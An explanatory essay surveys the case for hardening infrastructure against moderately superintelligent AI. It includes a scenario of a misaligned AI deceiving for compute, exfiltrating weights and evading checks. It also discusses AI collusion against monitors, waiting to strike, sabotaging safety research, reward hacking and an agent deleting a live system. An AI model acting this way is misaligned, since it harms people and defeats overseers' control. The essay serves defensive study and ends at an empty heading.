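# Hardening the World Against Moderately Superintelligent AI

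## What does hardening the world against AI mean?

Hardening the world against AI is a proposal for living with artificial intelligence that might escape human control. Its supporters want to strengthen whatever such an AI would have to break, capture or get round to do great harm, including computer networks, companies that make DNA to order, power grids, public health systems and the judgement of officials. With good enough defences, an AI somewhat more capable than people could turn against its makers and still fail. Researchers could then study what went wrong and try again, which they could not do if the first serious failure were fatal.

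Suppose a company trains an AI to run long software projects. The training rewards finished projects, and the system comes to value computing power enough to deceive people for it. The company's tests miss this. The system copies its own parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server and looks for more machines to run on. It probes the large cloud providers, whose engineers have rebuilt their core software, and finds no way in, but it breaks into a smaller firm with careless security. From there it tries to open bank accounts under false names, and identity checks catch most of them. It also orders strands of DNA, but the supplier screens the order and rejects it. By then, other AI systems that monitor networks for stray models have flagged the traffic. The smaller firm's host cuts off the machines, and the AI company shuts down the original system. Its engineers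 use a full log of what the system did to trace the behaviour to the way they rewarded it, then change the training and test whether the change works.

The company in this story got its AI wrong but survived, which took a good deal of luck and preparation. Its defences were in place before the AI made its attempt, somebody noticed the attempt, the AI found no unguarded route, and the engineers read the log correctly.

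### The terms

Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour what its developers and users intend. The system in the story was misaligned from the end of its training, and it became a rogue AI on the night it began to act against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. A misaligned system may not go rogue for a long time, either because it has no opportunity to act on its aims or because behaving well suits them for the time being. Most writers on the subject worry about takeover, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control over humanity against its will. A rogue AI could also kill a great many people without coming close to takeover, and hardening should make both outcomes less likely.

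Hardening means changing the world outside the AI so that a given AI can do less damage or gain less power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI labour for AI safety, lists the main kinds. Better computer security makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out of a laboratory or hack into other people's machines. Monitoring makes it harder for a rogue AI to operate unseen. Other tools would detect and block attempts to manipulate people. Countermeasures would also limit the harm from specific attacks; for biological weapons, these include cheap diagnostics and faster vaccine production. Carlsmith also lists "eating free energy", which means having well-behaved AIs compete across the economy so that a rogue one finds less easy money and influence to pick up. He doubts that safety effort does the most good there. He hopes that AIs will do much of the work on the other kinds.

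"Moderately superintelligent", the loosest of the terms, describes an AI that is better than the best humans at many important tasks but still limited enough that strong defences might stop it. There is no agreed measure for this, partly because an AI's abilities can be uneven. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks. A system could fall well short of that and still be far better than any person in one field. For example, an AI might find software flaws faster than every security team in the world but be bad at the practical planning of a laboratory experiment. Its average ability would be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. It could come close to overwhelming the people who defend software, yet be only a mediocre opponent for those who defend against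 pandemics, at least until it found a person to do the laboratory work.

It is also hard to choose what to compare an AI with. Peterson and colleagues describe corporations, nation states and human civilisation as superintelligences that already exist. By that standard, outperforming the best individual is a fairly low bar. An AI could do so in many fields and still be weaker than a large government with its own staff, budgets and machines.

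Some writers therefore grade AIs by what they could do to the world. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis of whether attack or defence has the advantage, uses the term "takeover-level AI" for the systems that matter most. But whether an AI is at takeover level depends partly on the world it is in. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and one of the proposal's best-known supporters, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people can influence whether the leading AI is powerful enough to eliminate everyone else. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" also depends on the world, since it is the range in which AIs can help greatly with safety but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place.

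If "moderately superintelligent" just means "stoppable by strong defences", then strong defences can stop such a system by definition. The debatable claim is that some AIs will be strong enough to take over today's world but too weak to take over a world that people could realistically build. Sceptics can accept every definition above and still reply that this range of capability is so narrow that AI development will pass through it in a few months.

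### How hardening differs from the other responses

Most work on AI safety tries to make the model itself safe. Developers train it to have the right aims and refuse dangerous requests, and they try to examine its inner workings for signs of trouble. If this worked perfectly, a developer would not need to harden anything against its own systems. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives several reasons to expect that these measures won't be enough. Developers don't have to install safeguards, and users can often remove them cheaply, especially from open-weight models (models whose parameters are published, so that anyone can run or alter them). Falling costs will bring dangerous abilities within reach of small groups, and perhaps of individuals. Many abilities are also useful for both attack and defense. A model that can find flaws in software helps the firm that wants to fix them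 as well as the thief, so removing the ability would hurt the firm too.

A second response is to confine the model, since it may be misaligned. The laboratory restricts what the AI can reach, watches its output and guards its parameters against theft. Confinement overlaps with hardening because the two share much of their engineering. The same secure operating system could keep an AI inside a laboratory's servers or keep it out of a hospital's. But confinement depends on the organisation that runs the AI, and it protects nobody from an AI that someone else runs. Peterson and colleagues gave this as their main reason for looking beyond the laboratory. They argued that even if the first AGI sat in an impenetrable virtual box, the knowledge of how to build an AGI would spread quickly, and some people would build their own and release them. The only limits on a released AI would then be the rules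 that other systems could enforce, and those rules would be only as sound as the computers those systems run on.

The remaining response is not to build the dangerous system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, favours this response. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present understanding or methods. Someone who believes that will see hardening as a minor concern at best. The two policies are compatible, though. Buterin wants hardening and also thinks that slowing superintelligence down is good, because a civilisation with more time can prepare more. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* leans more towards hardening as a substitute for a pause. It argues that if aligned AIs could decisively favour the defence,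 the world might rely less on pauses, which are hard to agree on internationally. Supporters of hardening should take into account the risk that a defence people wrongly believe in could remove the pressure for a pause, leaving them with neither a pause nor a working defence.

Limiting who gets powerful AI is a middle course between building it and not building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a plan written for governments, includes nonproliferation to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a set of priorities for an imagined leading developer, also lists nonproliferation and "AI defense" as separate routes, along with cheaper safety methods and efforts to persuade other developers to use them. Until AI has sped up AI software research roughly threefold, the developer is to spend most of its preparation on raising awareness, getting ready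 to draw safety research out of AIs, and extreme security for itself, rather than on hardening the world.

### Protection against people, and against other people's models

Hardening protects a target regardless of who is attacking it. This sets hardening apart from the other responses and makes it attractive even to people who think rogue AI is unlikely. For example, a DNA supplier's screening rule works the same way whether an order comes from a terrorist, a careless student or an AI with its own aims. The rule still works even if a foreign company publishes a model with no safeguards.

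An AI takeover attempt would probably strain the defences more than criminal misuse. A criminal who misuses a published model usually has a weaker AI than the best in the world, while defenders can use the best. When the rogue AI is the leading developer's newest system, it may be stronger than anything the defenders have, and it may itself have been helping to run the defences. Buterin's hope of surviving an attack by the leading AI therefore depends on three conditions that a defence against ordinary criminals could do without: local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to bother with defence. Success against misuse is thus some evidence, but fairly weak evidence, that the defences would prevent a takeover.

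Supporters also disagree about how freely models should be published. Those with little faith in defence will want to keep dangerous models scarce. Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he wants capabilities to spread enough to preserve a balance of power. He does not, however, call faster progress at the frontier good just because the work is open source. His slogan is "armor the sheep", which he prefers to hunting down all the wolves. In his view, that hunt needs a dominant power with universal surveillance, and a powerful AI could capture that apparatus and turn it on everyone. Nonproliferation requires some hunting of wolves, so the two positions conflict.

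### Where the idea came from

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote their 2017 paper at the Foresight Institute in California. It drew on the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's 1986 proposal for an "active shield", a network of deployed devices that would detect and counter attacks by molecular machines. The 2017 paper added an order in which to build defences. Today's cyber attacks are a small part of what an AGI could do, so a world that is safe against AGI must already be safe against cyber attack. For a similar reason, a world that is safe against advanced nanotechnology must already be safe against biological attack. Defenders could therefore start with the nearer danger, and their work would also count towards defence against the later one. However, a world that had beaten today's hackers might still be helpless against an AGI.

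In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company, Magma, that is close to developing AI that could transform the world, and a watchdog, IAIA, that tracks such projects. In the first phase, Magma tries to make a system both very powerful and reliably aligned. In the second, it has such a system, but less cautious developers may soon release something dangerous, so Magma and IAIA use aligned AIs for "defense/deterrence/hardening". The third begins once the risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI has become very low. If the best safe systems could not contain the unsafe ones, Karnofsky proposed that governments clamp down on AI development, by force if necessary. His *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022) describes the dilemma that a developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but one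 who moves too slowly may leave someone less careful to cause it.

Hardening comes late in Karnofsky's 2022 story, when Magma has already aligned at least one powerful system and the defences are meant to hold off other developers' systems. The proposal to harden the world against moderately superintelligent AI is more ambitious, because it calls for defences early enough to protect people from an AI that its own developer has tried and failed to align. This means the work can't rely on the trusted, powerful AI that does the hardening in Karnofsky's story. Carlsmith's answer is to use earlier AIs that are still too weak to take over, and to let each round of safety work make the next generation safer to use.

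Buterin made a political contribution with his essay "My techno-optimism", published in late 2023 as a reply, Fortune (2023) reported, to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restates the essay's central idea and spells out the name as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin argues that societies should speed up technologies that help people defend themselves ahead of those that help attackers, and should favour technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it. This covers much more than AI. Carlsmith acknowledges the similarity to his own work but focuses on what AI labour can do for the alignment problem.

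In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea directly to AI takeover in a critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the same scenario. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors. This is a good objection to that scenario, but it depends on the second-strongest AI being close behind and on humanity's side. Buterin himself calls his arguments speculative and says they grow stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

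By then the idea had begun to attract people who wanted to build things. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, promoted a programme named "def/acc at EF" alongside its interview with Buterin. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) called for investment in defensive AI that would work like an immune system for digital infrastructure, detecting and containing abnormal activity before any human noticed it. The article also criticised AI companies for still putting most of their money into more capable general-purpose models.

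Programmes in 2025 and 2026 have adopted the word "resilience" for this work. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares it to adapting to climate change while also cutting emissions, and divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against the first harm and remedying what follows. For an AI that writes convincing fraudulent emails, avoidance could mean visibly enforced laws, defence could mean better spam filters, and remedy could mean compensating the victims. The essay cites road safety as an encouraging precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But those improvements took decades, and engineers and lawmakers learned from a very large number of accidents, each of which left almost everyone in society alive. Remedy also requires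 someone who can still provide it. After an AI takeover nobody could, so protection against that danger has to come entirely from avoidance and defence.

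## How would stronger defences make it safer to study more capable AI?

Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by letting them fail where failure does little harm. Karnofsky uses cars as his example in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Companies crash test cars, and drivers try new models on quiet roads. If a fault still gets through, it usually causes a handful of accidents, and the company recalls the cars and changes the design. Karnofsky wishes AI safety research worked the same way, so that developers could test a system and, if the test went badly, build it differently and test again.

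That routine only works if the engineers are still in charge after the accident, and after an AI takeover they would not be. Any set of defences has a takeover threshold, the level of capability at which an AI's attempt to take over could succeed. Stronger defences raise this threshold, so developers can study AIs that would have been too dangerous before. If a misaligned one tries to take over, it fails, and the developers find out why it tried.

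Suppose a misaligned AI needs a capability of 50, on an invented scale, to take over today's world, and hardening raises that threshold to 70. An AI at 60 could take over today's world but not the hardened one. It might still do serious damage there, but people would be around to investigate. Hardening doesn't improve the AI's aims, and an AI at 80 could take over either world.

### The first critical try

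The fear behind this argument is often expressed in a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) argues that an inability to learn from failure is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely. Sipping from a new bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, since a person killed by poison in it would learn nothing from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough. Carlsmith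 concludes that much of the worry comes from a separate claim, that developers cannot learn enough about AI from lower-stakes situations. He adds that they can learn from failures short of extinction, for example by catching an AI in the middle of a takeover attempt.

For Carlsmith, the first critical try comes when an AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people are safe only if AIs choose not to take over, whereas before they were safe because AIs couldn't. Hardening postpones the first critical try, and Carlsmith thinks people should aim to ensure that no single AI ever gains such an advantage.

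There may be no sharp threshold at which AI becomes able to take over. As Carlsmith notes, any takeover attempt has some probability of success. Developers could build an AI with a 1 per cent chance, then others with 5 and 20 per cent, without knowing which was the first that mattered. In that case, raising the threshold through stronger defences means lowering each AI's chance of success.

#### One AI alone, or many together

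Carlsmith distinguishes a unilateral advantage, where one AI could take over by itself, from a coordination advantage, where a group of AIs could take over only by cooperating. For example, a power company might use one AI to run its network and a second to watch the first. Neither could seize the network alone, because the other would raise the alarm or block it. But if both wanted to seize it and could secretly agree on a plan, the company would have no defence left.

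Carlsmith expects the AIs' advantage as a group to be harder to prevent. The obvious way to restrain a superintelligent AI is to use other superintelligent AIs against it, but together the AIs might then hold more power than everyone else. He sees some ways to avoid this. Some of the work could go to AI tools that do not act as agents, to technologies whose properties people can verify, or to people themselves. The AIs might also lack a private channel to conspire through. He thinks blocking such coordination could be an important line of defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but would be difficult against much stronger ones.

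The kind of hardening matters as well as the amount. An air filter or a program proved correct works the same way whatever goals the AIs around it have. A network of AI monitors could greatly raise the threshold for a lone rogue AI but do much less to stop a conspiracy that includes the monitors.

AIs could also overwhelm people without agreeing to act together. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping onto servers in one country and a second escaping in another, perhaps without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. A war, or the sight of one AI openly rebelling, could give many AIs a reason to act at once. Defenders who can repair damage quickly are better placed to handle this than those who have only strong perimeter defences.

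Carlsmith argues that if people rely on an AI being unable to take over even if it tried, that is a critical try too. A hardened world relies on its own defences instead of the AI's motives. This may well be safer, because testers can attack a hospital's network to see whether it holds, while nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over to test its motives. But a mistake about the defences would be just as final, and it is hard to know whether they would hold against an opponent smarter than the people who built them.

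One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that people might lose meaningful control without any AI or group of AIs gaining such an advantage. On this view, as AI becomes more capable, people lose their role in decisions before there is an opportunity for takeover. Defences against attack would do little to prevent that loss of control.

### The safety range and the sweet spot

In a later series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith describes the developer's task with a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, so it needs to know where the range ends. It can extend the range, which Carlsmith calls safety progress, or hold the frontier back.

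Carlsmith counts hardening the world as safety progress, alongside work on an AI's motives, because both let people handle a more capable system safely. He compares AI development to exploring a cave coated in toxic slime that is hard to see. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, evaluation of risk is a torch that shows it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until it has gone. Hardening would raise the level of capability that developers can handle safely, but a developer who evaluates risk poorly could still exceed that level.

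A reader of the series complained that "safety range" was ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI a company could handle if it did everything right, or the most capable AI it would handle in practice, given the usual confusion inside a company. Carlsmith replied that he had named many such complications and left them out for simplicity. The distinction matters for hardening, which is most valuable if it also protects people from companies that do not do everything right.

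Carlsmith's sweet spot is the range of capability in which AIs could radically improve safety, if people can get them to do the work, but could not disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Suppose AIs become capable enough to help this much at 55 on the invented scale. If the takeover threshold is 50, there is no sweet spot, because any AI capable enough to help could also take over. If hardening raises the threshold to 70, the sweet spot runs from 55 to 70.

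This is what Carlsmith means by saying that better countermeasures expand the sweet spot. The upper limit depends only on what the AIs are able to do, so even a badly misaligned AI can be in the sweet spot as long as it has no workable route to takeover. That is why developers could make mistakes there without causing a takeover.

Developers would still need to be careful, because even an AI with no chance of takeover could waste years of their time. Carlsmith worries that power-seeking AIs might work honestly on making AI more capable while secretly sabotaging safety research. Even without sabotage, people might be unable to tell good safety research from bad.

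If developers can only slow down for a limited period, Carlsmith sees a case for slowing down inside the sweet spot. If they paused earlier, they would have less capable AIs to help them, and if they paused later, they would be working with AIs that could already take over. He does not think the argument is decisive. Restraining AI early might give governments and companies practice that makes later restraint easier, and he accepts that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to race ahead until AI is about to become too dangerous and then stop.

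The sweet spot may not exist, because AIs might become able to take over before they become very helpful, even with strong countermeasures. If it does exist, progress might be so fast that developers pass through it before they can use it. Carlsmith calls the stage beyond it the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. He expects that developers who keep going will eventually have to rely at least partly on the AIs' motives. Hardening would give them more time and better evidence for work on those motives, but they would still have to finish that work.

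### How much are extra attempts worth?

If people can survive a failed attempt to align an AI, they can try again, which makes eventual success more likely. Suppose a team has up to three attempts, each with an independent 0.3 probability of success. If any failure is fatal, the first attempt has to work, so the chance of success is 0.3. If people survive every failure, the team ends up without an aligned AI only if all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance of success is then about 0.66.

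Now let *s* be the probability that people survive any one failure. The team reaches a second attempt only if the first fails and people survive it, which has probability 0.7*s*. It reaches a third with probability (0.7*s*)². The overall chance of success is therefore

P = 0.3 × [1 + 0.7*s* + (0.7*s*)²].

| Chance of surviving each failure | An attempt succeeds | A failure is fatal | Three failures, all survived |
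|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 |

Improving the defences from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of success by about 17 percentage points and lowers the chance of a fatal failure by about 37. Most of the difference goes into the last column, where everyone is alive but nobody knows how to align the AI. That outcome is good if developers then stop, but if one of them continues anyway, the defences may only have delayed a fatal failure.

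Good defences and extra attempts also make each other more valuable. With unlimited attempts, the chance of success is 0.3/(1 − 0.7*s*). If people survive nine failures in ten, going from three attempts to unlimited attempts raises their chance of success from 0.61 to 0.81. If they survive only half, it rises only from 0.44 to 0.46.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions, among other things that the team learns enough from each failure to make a properly different attempt, but not enough to improve its odds. If it learned more, and its chance of success rose from 0.3 to 0.45 and then 0.6, it would have a 0.85 chance overall if it survived every failure. But the odds could also get worse, since later attempts would often involve more capable AIs that are harder to align and stop.

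The team must also notice its failures. Suppose it notices only half of them, and people survive all of those. It mistakes the others for successes and gives those AIs more and more power, until one of them takes over. The chance of success is then 0.44, the same as for a team that notices every failure but has defences that fail half the time.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan of this kind for early human-level systems. Developers examine a model with many different tests, and if they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. In a modest example Anthropic gives from its own work, staff found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

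Anthropic also warns that each time developers reject a model that fails the tests and train another, they put some selection pressure on the models to get past the tests. Even if the tests remain as reliable as before, some misaligned models will pass. If 30 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, which always passes, and the tests miss one misaligned model in ten, about 19 per cent of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only 1 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, the figure is about 91 per cent. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of repeats could go wrong.

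The most fragile assumption is that the attempts are independent. Different teams use similar training methods and read the same papers, so they may all be making the same mistake. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that one hidden flaw spoils every attempt, and that without the flaw each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. The first attempt still has a 0.3 chance of success. But if the world survives every failure, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 0.47, instead of the 0.66 it would be if they were independent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 0.5. If a shared flaw accounts for every failure, further attempts add nothing, and surviving helps only if one of the failures reveals the flaw.

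### Do lessons from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones?

All the attempts could share a flaw that failures might never reveal, and one obvious candidate is that an AI that cannot win may behave well until it can. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they think of him once they have power. As long as people decide which AIs to modify or shut down, almost any AI with long-term aims has a reason to behave, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if people could no longer stop it.

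Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen scandal. The company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and figuring out how the engines were programmed. Developers cannot run the equivalent of the road test, because it would mean giving the AI a real opportunity to disempower everyone. MIRI similarly argues that giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while they know you are watching, will not show you whether they would abuse real power.

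This objection is especially awkward for hardening, because an AI that knows it would lose to the defences has a good reason not to attack them. As the defences improve, more misaligned AIs may decide to wait, leaving developers with fewer failures to learn from. Ten years without an attack could mean that the alignment methods are working, or merely that the defences are deterring misaligned AIs. Developers would find out which when they used the same methods on an AI that could beat the defences.

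Some misaligned AIs would probably still reveal their misalignment. Waiting for better odds takes skill and self-control, and an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month may act now, despite poor odds, because it won't get another chance. However, if developers remove every AI that acts on poor odds, the remaining ones may be those that wait for better odds.

Developers could try to look inside the AI instead of relying on its behaviour. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky asks whether researchers will learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to detect deception or strange aims. He expected them to manage a basic version of this if transformative AI was several decades away, and gave them about even odds if it was less than a decade away. Anthropic is fairly confident about AIs that are not far above human level, because to escape all the company's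 tests, such a model would have to hide its intentions in both its internal workings and its written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities from many fake ones. Anthropic expects this confidence to fade as AIs become substantially superhuman. MIRI is much more pessimistic, and warns that if developers reject models for having dangerous thoughts, they may only end up with models that hide those thoughts.

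#### When the weaker AI isn't hiding anything

Karnofsky's "lab mice" problem is that an AI too limited to manipulate anyone can't show researchers what manipulation by AI would look like, just as a researcher who studies medicine only in mice may miss something that happens only in people. The weaker AI isn't deceiving anyone in this case. Karnofsky was writing about systems that could hardly manipulate people, and AI has since come closer to being able to. MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Anthropic's researchers trained an AI with secret instructions. The AI then hid them during evaluations, although it reasoned incompetently about when to lie. In 2025 Anthropic listed several later experiments in which some uses of standard training methods had produced models that tried to subvert human control.

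Hardening helps more with the lab mice problem than with the King Lear problem. If AI has to be more capable before it becomes dangerous, researchers can safely study AIs that are more like the ones they fear. They might see deception become more skilled and learn which remedies stop working as it does.

MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes a difficulty that it says fits neither of the problems he describes. If an AI could achieve more by deceiving people, that is a fact about the world, and a capable AI is good at discovering and using such facts. Developers can train it to avoid every form of deception they think of, but as it learns new ways to reason, it may discover the same advantage in a way the training didn't cover. MIRI compares this to hiding the fact that the Earth is round from a mind that is learning trigonometry. Because the AI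 wasn't already planning to deceive anyone, even a perfect reading of its earlier intentions would have found nothing wrong. Developers also can't easily remove the ability that causes the problem, because it is what makes the AI useful.

If MIRI is right about this, a correct diagnosis and a successful repair at one level of capability may not hold at the next. Hardening would let developers see some repairs fail without disaster, but they could not use it to predict whether the latest repair would survive the next increase in capability.

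#### The dispute over gradual progress

MIRI put *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and reposted it on a discussion forum that August. Some of the strongest objections in the comments came from readers who shared much of its alarm, including one who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. These readers complained that the essay skipped a stage, possibly lasting several years, when AIs are roughly as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security but not yet far better. During that stage, researchers could study how serious misalignment arises, put the AIs to work on alignment, and use them to guard against stronger systems. One critic thought that a three-year stage would make takeover about a third as likely. How long it would last is disputed.

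The critics' main argument was that AIs might start wanting to take over at a different level of capability from the one at which they could succeed. Many people plot against others, for example, but hardly any of them could overpower humanity. If AIs begin to plot long before they could win, developers would have a good chance of catching clumsy plotters and could test ways of preventing the behaviour. If AIs begin to plot only when they are far more capable than people, developers would until then have very capable assistants that were not working against them. The danger is greatest if AIs begin to plot at about the point where they become able to win.

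Hardening raises the level of capability AIs need to win, without changing the level at which they start to plot. If plotting begins at 45 on the invented scale, raising the threshold for winning from 50 to 70 widens the range in which researchers can study it from 5 points to 25.

A defender of MIRI's essay compared studying AI to raising a dragon in a city. The citizens may learn a great deal while the dragon is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and they will then depend on what they learned when it was weaker. The defender argued that this is true even if the dragon grows slowly, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners. In the defender's example, 24 things change between the safe stage and the deadly one. Careful researchers might see early signs of 12 and think of another 6, leaving 6 unforeseen. Everyone dies if those 6 changes cause a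 third of the researchers' remedies to fail.

The critics accepted that nobody could remove all the risk from this step, but denied that it would probably fail. They argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who predicts failure should say which new conditions will cause it. The defender named several, including AIs becoming smarter than any individual and then smarter than humanity, and each generation of AIs writing the next. The critics replied that these changes need not all come at once if progress is gradual.

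Another reader questioned the arithmetic, since it might be enough for two thirds of the remedies to still work, depending on how they fit together. With three independent remedies that each have a two-thirds chance of working, the chance of exposing a plotting AI is 26/27, or about 0.96, if any one of them is enough. If all three have to work, it is 8/27, or about 0.30. A set of alarms can be closer to the first case, while a training method that needs every part to be right is closer to the second. But the 0.96 figure assumes independence, and an AI that has learned to fool one alarm may have learned something about how to fool the others.

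The critics answer the claim that a new and more dangerous setting is enough by itself to make failure likely. They also make a good case that developers can learn from faults that appear well below the takeover threshold, as the cheating in Claude 3.7 did. But they do not show that an AI that behaves well behind strong defences will still behave well when it can beat them. To show that, developers would need evidence about the AI's aims that does not depend on its behaviour, and hardening can only give them more time to find it. The critic who argued hardest for trial and error added that AI companies would probably be far more reckless than the careful researchers in the argument.

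## Which routes to catastrophe would have to be closed?

An AI could try to seize power in more ways than anyone can list. It might black out cities, release a pathogen, blackmail ministers, or spend ten years making itself indispensable to an army. Defenders who prepared for each plan separately would probably miss some. But most plans need the same few things: computers to run on, money, people or robots to do physical work, time before anyone notices, and some way to threaten or disable whoever resists. Defenders can restrict these without knowing which plan the AI has chosen.

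### What a hostile AI would need

An AI can act only while some machine is running it. A rogue AI can stay on its developer's machines and hide its activity, or it can copy itself to machines elsewhere. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety to work out what traces such an AI would leave. They think the best place to look is the network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on one of those models must send every step of its reasoning there. They concede that outsiders would see much less of an AI running entirely on local hardware. No one had tested their methods on a real case when they wrote in June, because they knew of no confirmed one.

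An AI could use money to buy computers and help. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI would have to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain its copies, and adapt to changes in circumstances or security measures in order to spread by itself. It would have trouble passing the identity checks that banks normally require, but it could avoid them by using cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that people should count mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, because an AI could easily exchange it for goods and services.

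Until robots are common, an AI also needs people to sign leases, install machines and handle chemicals. Karnofsky expects that it could recruit them through deception, blackmail, or an honest offer to treat its helpers well once it is in charge. Some might never learn that they were working for an AI. The AI would need human help until machines could replace the people who run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. If it killed those people before then, it would soon stop working.

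A rogue AI is easiest to stop early. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which discusses how armed forces should prepare for AI, warns that sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may stop working once a rogue AI can replicate and has secured its own computing or energy.

How much weaponry the AI needs depends on its goal. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes his team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. The team thought some people would probably survive even if the AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could also make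 the planet uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases, if it could produce them without inspectors noticing.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the intent to do so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. This is more reassuring about extinction than about takeover. An AI seeking obedience would only have to make a credible threat to governments, and one that already had lasting control over humanity could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

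### How one defence can block many plans

Suppose an AI has twenty plans that all depend on renting computers under a false name. If defenders discover and block one plan, nineteen remain. If cloud companies instead check their customers well enough to reject nine in ten false applications, an application for any of the twenty plans is only a tenth as likely to succeed as before.

The AI can apply again, though. With a one in ten chance each time, twenty independent applications give it an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one account. So the check also has to alert someone when it refuses an application. If half of the refusals lead someone to find the AI and shut it down, its chance of ever getting an account is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 per cent, even if it keeps applying indefinitely. Investigating refusals can therefore make a mediocre check more effective than a strong one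 that nobody monitors.

The AI may also find substitutes. If it can't rent computers, it might steal time on them or persuade a person to rent them. Meeting one need also helps it meet others, since money buys computers, and more computers can run more copies of the AI to earn money. Defenders therefore have to make all the easy substitutes hard. That is a much larger job than guarding one company's sign-up page, but still smaller than anticipating every plan.

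This approach is weakest where people have already given the AI what it needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an AI with dangerous abilities also needs a setting that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm, and that experts disagree about which abilities it would need. A bank or ministry that hands its work to an AI supplies that access. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as a separate threat, nearer than escape because it requires no ability that AIs lack today. In their example, from December 2025, someone at Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent wasn't hostile, but a hostile one in the same position would not have needed to rent or steal anything.

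### Could AIs no smarter than people win by numbers?

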